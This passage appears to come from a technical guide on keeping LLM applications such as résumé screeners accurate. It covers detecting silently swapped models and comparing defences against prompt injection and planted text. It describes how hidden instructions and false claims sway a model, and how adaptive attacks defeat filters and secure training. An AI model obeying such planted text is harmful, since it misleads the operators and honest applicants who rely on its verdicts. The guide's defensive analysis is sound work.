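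To find such prompts, they send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. A check then consists of five of these prompts, sent three times each. If both answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times with a chance of 1 in 4. For all five prompts together, the chance is

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^5=\frac{1}{1024}$$

That is rare for one check, but hourly checks for a year would produce eight or nine such coincidences. So when the researchers tested 53 commercial services, they counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

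*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends 800 very short requests per check and adds up the evidence over time. At the first check after the change, the tool detected a new model, a new version, different server software and compression, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the supplier Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another supplier, nearly every check raised an alarm, so an operator there could not use the alarms to tell when a particular change happened.

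The inexpensive test by Miao and colleagues, mentioned earlier in the discussion of resellers, sends a model five simple requests 50 times each, such as to pick a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the counts identify them. Miao and colleagues report over 99.5% correct decisions for four current models. That average covers 15 substitutes for every genuine model, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 94%. The result is good evidence that the test catches substitutes, but it could still raise false alarms in up to 8% of cases when the model is genuine.

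| Method | Requests per check | Reported detection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 | Median power 77.4% at 5% false alarms | Weak on very slight compression |
| Log probabilities | 10 | AUC 0.915 | Few suppliers return them |
| Near-ties | 15 | AUC 0.9 | No suitable prompts on about a quarter of services |
| Repeated fingerprints (Leshin and colleagues) | 800 | Next check for all changes tried except a small one in temperature | No overall false-alarm rate |
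| Simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on four models | Changed settings also raise alarms |

The detection figures are not comparable because the benchmarks contain different changes. For a developer who uses one supplier directly, the near-tie method is probably the best first choice because it is cheap to run and needs no cooperation from the supplier. None of the tests can detect a supplier that recognises test questions and sends only those to the right model.

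### Checking one decision

The operator can test a single suspicious verdict with the repeated runs described earlier for a document that contains planted text. If the screener passes the applicant 80% of the time with the suspect passage and 40% without it, about 20 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Operators often don't know which passage to suspect. An expert can first mark the passages that the verdict should depend on. The operator then removes everything else and runs the document again. If the verdict changes, the cause is in the removed text, and the operator can find it by restoring half of that text at a time. This works better than removing each passage in turn, which is misleading because even a résumé with no attack in it fails once its only relevant job is removed.

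Software can run a version of this check for hidden text on every document. It reads the text from an image of the page and gives the application only the words a person would see. A screener that passes 200 applicants a month could rerun just those 200, since an applicant who plants text wants to pass. At the earlier example's 2.3 cents per request, that costs $4.60 a month. If 7% of verdicts change by chance, about 14 of the 200 will differ even without hidden text, so a changed verdict should lead to repeated runs before anybody accuses an applicant. Like the page-based detectors, this check misses false claims in ordinary type.

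Another option is to give the case to a second model, preferably from a different supplier, and have a person decide whenever the two disagree. Suppose the application is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the second model in 930. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 113 cases, including 46 or 47 of the application's 50 errors. But models tend to get the same cases wrong. If the second model also gets half of those 50 wrong, only 25 of the errors appear among the disagreements.

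Planted text can also mislead both models. A second model would still catch many attacks, because the same text can work far better on one model than on another, as the false claim of relaxed job requirements did. The person who settles a disagreement should see the document as it appears on the page, but not the models' verdicts. That person should also review a small random sample of the cases where the models agree, because errors that both models make would otherwise stay hidden.

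### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm, the operator first rules out a fault in the measurement by rerunning the failed tasks, checking the judge against the human marks, and checking that the reference answers are still correct. If the score recovers on the rerun, the cause may be chance or a brief fault at the supplier, and the time of the alarm is worth recording in case more alarms follow.

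If the loss is real, the combination of results narrows the search.

| Reference tasks | Audit of real cases | Test for a changed model | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Change | The supplier's model or settings |
| Worse | Worse | No change | The developer's own prompt, tools and documents |
| Steady | Worse | No change | New kinds of cases, or planted text |
| Steady | Steady | Change | Tasks that the reference set doesn't cover |
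| Steady | Steady | No change, but a user complains | The single decision |

"Steady" means that any fall in accuracy was too small for the sample to detect. With 220 reference tasks, a loss of two points would usually go unnoticed.

When the score on the reference tasks falls, the operator looks for the last change before the drop and restores the earlier version. If accuracy returns, that change is the likely cause. If several things changed together, the operator reintroduces them one at a time and reruns the tasks after each. If the saved record contains no change, the operator should run the same tasks directly through the supplier's interface, and through a second supplier of the same model if there is one.

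If accuracy has fallen only on real cases, the operator sorts the errors by language, length, subject and sender. Errors spread across a new kind of case suggest that the application was never suited to it. Errors that all favour the people who wrote the documents are more suspicious, and the operator should run the checks on single decisions for those documents and anything else from the same senders.

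If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the operator cannot rerun it, and the search may end without proof. The operator can then compare new answers only with those stored before the change, so the full text of each baseline answer is worth saving along with its mark.

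## Repairing an application without weakening it further

An operator who traces lost accuracy to a configuration fault can usually undo the change, for example by restoring the old prompt. Planted text is harder to fix because the operator can't stop people from sending it. Every defence against it also changes how the application treats legitimate documents, so a repair can cause more wrong answers than it prevents. The operator therefore has to rerun the tests both with and without the attack after a repair. It also matters whether anyone has tested the defence against attackers who knew about it.

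### Rewriting the system prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a better system prompt. They took one application whose prompt set no limits and another whose prompt was well designed. On each of four platforms, they built two copies of the first application, one with its original prompt and one with that prompt rewritten to resemble the second application's, including explicit limits on what the application may do. They ran the procedure five times.

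The rewritten applications performed between 5.3% and 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks, depending on the platform and base model. The 80% matches a case on AgentBuilder, where an application went from performing 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to 3. Going from 19 tasks to 18 would be a 5.3% reduction. Because the reduction varies with the base model, a developer who changes models has to test the limits again.

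The researchers didn't measure accuracy on tasks within scope, so the result doesn't show that explicit limits protect the core function. For example, a rule that limits an application to résumé screening doesn't help against planted text that asks for a favourable screening, because that request is within scope.

A prompt can also become too strict. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, describe a program that rewrites prompts while keeping several costs below fixed limits. A language model proposes new versions, and the program tests them and ranks them by accuracy minus a weighted penalty for each cost. After each round it adjusts the weights:

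$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i+\beta\,(c_i-\tau_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the measured cost, $\tau_i$ its limit, $\lambda_i$ its weight (never below zero) and $\beta$ the step size. If the best prompts refuse too many harmless requests, the weight on refusals rises, and the next round focuses more on reducing them.

In a chatbot test, the chatbot with its original prompt answered 93.0% of arithmetic questions correctly and refused 17.2% of harmless requests. One version of the program found a prompt that gave 92.2% accuracy and 10.2% refusals, and another found one that gave 89.8% and 7.8%. The percentages fit a test of 128 questions, so the accuracy losses would be one question and four questions. In a separate test on airline customer service, accuracy with GPT-5.1 fell from 55% to 45%, although the paper's text says that no setting lost accuracy. A developer could use the same method with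 the downgrade rate as one of the quantities to reduce, though Dong and colleagues didn't test planted text.

The prompt can also mark where an outsider's text begins and ends. Fixed markers are weak, since an attacker who knows them can write the closing marker and continue as if the developer were speaking. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) therefore picks a random pair of markers for each request. In tests on a summariser with this defence, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.

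For an attacker who knows the whole list of markers, the researchers calculated the risk. With $n$ pairs, and an average success rate of $\bar p$ when the attacker guesses the wrong pair, it is

$$\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar p$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar p=5\%$, the result is 5.95%. Almost all of that comes from $\bar p$, so a longer list would hardly help. The calculation assumes that knowing the list doesn't help an attacker write text that works with any marker. Even at 5.95%, an applicant who sends the same résumé to fifty firms with this defence has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Markers do nothing against data injection, because the model is supposed to use the text between them as evidence.

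### Filtering planted instructions out of the input

A filter removes the planted text and lets the application process the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a document but leave out any planted instructions. They used about 19,000 ordinary tasks, adding instructions at the start, the end or random points. They also included untouched documents, which the filter had to copy in full.

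The filter reads the developer's task as well as the document, because some instructions belong in the document, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. A version trained without the task blocked every attack in one benchmark but also deleted many harmless sentences. Early versions sometimes made up an ending for the document instead of copying the original. An operator can catch that kind of error with a few lines of code that check whether the output contains only words from the original, in their original order, since the filter should only delete text.

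The table shows results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated assistants. The attack is the strongest of the four tried against the undefended model.

| Defence | User's tasks completed, clean | User's tasks completed, attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Fixed markers around the outside text | 77.3% | 55.1% | 30.9% |
| User's request repeated after the outside text | 82.5% | 69.3% | 18.9% |
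| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.4% | 0.0% |

The middle column matters most for someone worried about a downgrade. Repeating the request lets far more attacks through than DataFilter does, but the assistant completes nearly as many of the user's tasks, and the clean score doesn't fall. Repetition takes only one extra line in the prompt, so it makes sense to try it first, but it isn't reliable. On another benchmark, it raised the success rate of the simplest attack on GPT-4o from 14.1% to 17.2%.

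PromptArmor stopped almost every attack but lowered performance on clean tasks by 9 points, because it sometimes removed harmless content. DataFilter lowered it by 2 points here and by about 1 on average over two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter raises the cost of a GPT-5.1 request from 1.40 to 1.45 cents and adds about half a second. DataFilter works poorly when the developer's instructions are very long, so a screener with a detailed job description in its prompt should give the filter a short version of the task.

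The researchers also tested the filter against attackers who knew about it. Handwritten texts aimed at the filter succeeded at most 1% of the time. A much stronger attack, in which a reasoning model kept improving the text, succeeded 83% of the time with DataFilter, 93% with PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Some of the successful texts were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task. The assistant still completed 76.3% of the user's tasks under this attack, because the attacker wanted an extra action, not a wrong answer. So the filter can fail, but the 83% doesn't measure how often an attacker could make the application give a wrong verdict.

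DataFilter is unlikely to help against data injection. It is designed for planted text that contains commands, and it is instructed to keep material relevant to the task. An invented job on a résumé is highly relevant to screening, so the filter will probably keep it.

### Passing on only the visible text

The application can remove hidden claims as well as hidden instructions by always working from the words that OCR finds on the page, as in the earlier check on single decisions. For résumés, Mu and colleagues recommend converting the file to plain text and stripping out zero-size and off-screen content, which takes less computing than OCR. They also advise keeping the original and the cleaned copy so that someone can later check what the software removed.

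The rule-based version can miss text hidden by a method its rules don't cover. The OCR version can misread legitimate text. If it gets one character in 1,000 wrong, a résumé of 3,000 characters will contain about three errors. Most will do no harm, but a wrong digit in a date could make an applicant appear to have five fewer years of experience. The software can avoid some of these errors by using OCR only to decide which passages are visible and then taking the wording from the file. That brings back the risk from look-alike and reordering characters, so wherever the file's text and the OCR text differ, the software should use the OCR text or send the passage to a human reader.

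Good measurements of how well this repair protects an application, and how much it reduces accuracy, are hard to find. Like the page-based detectors, it does nothing about an invented job listed on a résumé in ordinary black type, although a visible instruction to the model would look strange to a recruiter.

### Training the model, or running it several times

Someone who can retrain the base model can teach it to ignore instructions in documents. The training examples pair clean and doctored inputs with the right answers to the developer's task. Meta SecAlign was trained this way. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Llama 3.1 8B without this training on several tasks, including sorting news articles into four topics.

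| News articles sorted correctly | Untreated model | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79% | 85% |
| With a strong handwritten attack | 9% | 84% |
| With text optimised on the model's weights | 1% | 1% |

The training did not reduce accuracy on clean articles, and it nearly eliminated the effect of the handwritten attack. It did not protect the core function against text that a program had optimised using the model's weights. An attacker can optimise text this way directly only against models whose weights are available, but those are also the models that developers can retrain. Defences don't always preserve accuracy on clean inputs this well. Those in the résumé experiment, which included similar training, reduced acceptances of honest applicants by about two-fifths.

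SecInfer, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged. It generates five answers to the same input, each with one of several system prompts that suggest different ways of reasoning. If the task has a fixed list of answers, the software discards any answer not on the list and takes the most common of the rest. For longer answers, it groups similar ones, and a judge model picks the group that best fits the developer's task. The judge can also reject every group, which leaves the user with no answer.

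Existing attacks produced the attacker's desired response at most 2% of the time, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. On an 8-billion-parameter model, average time per task rose from 0.09 to 0.61 seconds, or to 0.22 seconds with the five runs on separate chips. An operator who rents a model pays for all five runs, so the contract application from the earlier cost example would go from 2.3 cents per request to at least 11.5 cents.

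The researchers then tested six attacks designed against SecInfer. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 6% of the time. But when the attacker knew the system prompts and optimised the text against them, the model's score on its own tasks fell from clean scores of 0.29 to 0.86 to between 0.01 and 0.12, which is a success for an attacker who only wants the application to fail. When the prompts stayed secret, the application kept roughly half to two-thirds of its clean score.

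SecInfer also does little when the attacker wants a different answer to the same question. In a test where the developer's task and the planted task were both to classify text as positive or negative, it reduced attack success only from 90% to 79%. Both answers were on the permitted list, so checking against the list could not rule out the wrong one. A résumé screener has the same problem, because "suitable" is a valid answer.

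Voting alone can't solve this. Suppose planted text makes each of five answers wrong with probability $p$, independently. The majority is wrong with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

At $p=0.3$ this is 16%, so voting roughly halves the damage. At $p=0.7$ it is 84%, so voting makes a text that usually works succeed even more often.

### Changing the process

A fixed workflow limits what a user can ask for. Among the 199 store applications that Zhang and colleagues tested, 27 failed simple general questions, such as how many seasons a year has. Some accepted only certain kinds of input or took every user through the same steps, such as an IQ test with ten set questions. These 27 rarely did tasks outside their own category. Others asked the model to check that each request was on topic, a check that users could get around more easily. Like the prompt experiment, this is evidence about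 out-of-scope use. A fixed workflow can still produce a wrong verdict if one of its steps processes a doctored résumé.

Splitting the decision into extraction and judgement gives planted text fewer ways to affect it. In résumé screening, for example, a model first fills in a form with each employer, the start and end dates, and the line of the résumé that supports them. Ordinary code then adds up the years and compares the total with the number the vacancy requires. The form has no field for instructions, and a claim that the employer has relaxed the requirements can't change the required number in the code.

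The defence test in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, provides useful test cases for this design. It used three kinds of planted instruction: one dictated the verdict, one claimed official permission for an exception, and one lowered the standard of evidence. Extraction should stop the first two, but the third could still lead the model to record related experience as the experience the vacancy requires. Asking for job titles and dates instead of a yes or no makes this attack harder.

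Extraction doesn't stop invented facts, because the form has fields for them. *ResumeShield* aims to keep an applicant's words from reaching the model as instructions, but that doesn't stop invented facts either.

This design's clean accuracy needs its own test. If the model fills in each of five required fields correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right for about 90% of applicants ($0.98^5$). One mistake can fail an applicant who meets every requirement, while someone who lacks four will usually fail anyway, so extraction errors mostly harm the best applicants. Code that sends incomplete forms to a person, instead of rejecting them, would avoid some of this harm.

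People can't review everything, so the operator has to choose which cases they see. In the earlier threshold model, a planted claim lifts applicants only slightly past the threshold. If the threshold is 70 and a claim adds at most 5 points, a person who reviews everyone scoring from 70 to 75 will see every applicant who passed because of a claim. But a planted instruction that the LLM follows might produce a score of 95, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of applicants who scored above 75.

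The cost of a mistake matters as well as the score. Review is worthwhile if the chance that it corrects an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $5 and a wrong decision costs $2,000, that chance must exceed 0.25%. The reviewer should see the page as displayed, and still has to check its visible claims with former employers.

The repairs differ most in what they do about false claims.

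| Repair | Tested with attackers who knew it | Hidden false claim | Visible false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope in the prompt | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random markers | By calculation | Nothing | Nothing |
| DataFilter | Yes, and the strongest attack usually worked | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Visible text only | Apparently not | Removes it | Nothing |
| Meta SecAlign | Yes, and optimised text defeated it | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
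| SecInfer | Yes, and the application's own answers suffered badly | Little | Little |
| Extraction before judgement | Apparently not | Stops false criteria but not false facts | Stops false criteria but not false facts |
| Human review | Apparently not | Works if the reviewer sees only the page | Works if the reviewer checks the facts |

### Choosing between two repairs

Suppose a screener reads 10,000 résumés a month, and 100 of them, all from unfit applicants, contain planted text. The developer could retrain the model to distrust claims without dates or employers, but the model would then also reject some honest applicants who write briefly. Alternatively, the developer could give the model only the visible text and send the 150 files with the largest mismatches to a person, at $3 each. All the figures are invented.

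| | No repair | Retrained model | Visible text and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted résumés that pass | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Accuracy on the 9,900 clean résumés | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Wrong verdicts on clean résumés | 495 | 594 | 495 |
| All wrong verdicts | 535 | 604 | 511 |
| Review cost | $0 | $0 | $450 |

The retrained model gives the best protection against attacks, but it makes 69 more mistakes a month than the unrepaired application. It prevents 30 successful attacks and adds 99 ordinary errors, because honest résumés are much more common than attacks. A developer who looked only at the attack score would choose the retrained model and make the screener worse overall.

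The two kinds of error may not cost the same, though. Suppose an ordinary error costs $50 and a successful attack costs $k$ times as much. The review then costs as much as 9 ordinary errors, and the monthly totals, in units of one ordinary error, are

$$495+40k \qquad 594+10k \qquad 504+16k$$

for no repair, the retrained model, and visible text with review. The retrained model is better than no repair if $k$ is above 3.3, but better than visible text with review only if $k$ is above 15. An unfit applicant who reaches an interview probably doesn't cost 15 times as much as an ordinary error, so the employer should choose visible text with review. With the same figures, a company whose auditor guards customers' assets should choose the retrained model, because a single missed theft could cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm.

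The choice depends heavily on the one-point loss in clean accuracy. If retraining actually lowers clean accuracy by two points, the retrained model is the better choice only when $k$ is above 31.5, and if retraining doesn't lower it at all, the retrained model is better at any value of $k$. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% requires running about 2,350 tasks before and after the repair, by the same calculation as for a reference task set. With only a few hundred tasks, the developer could easily choose the wrong repair.
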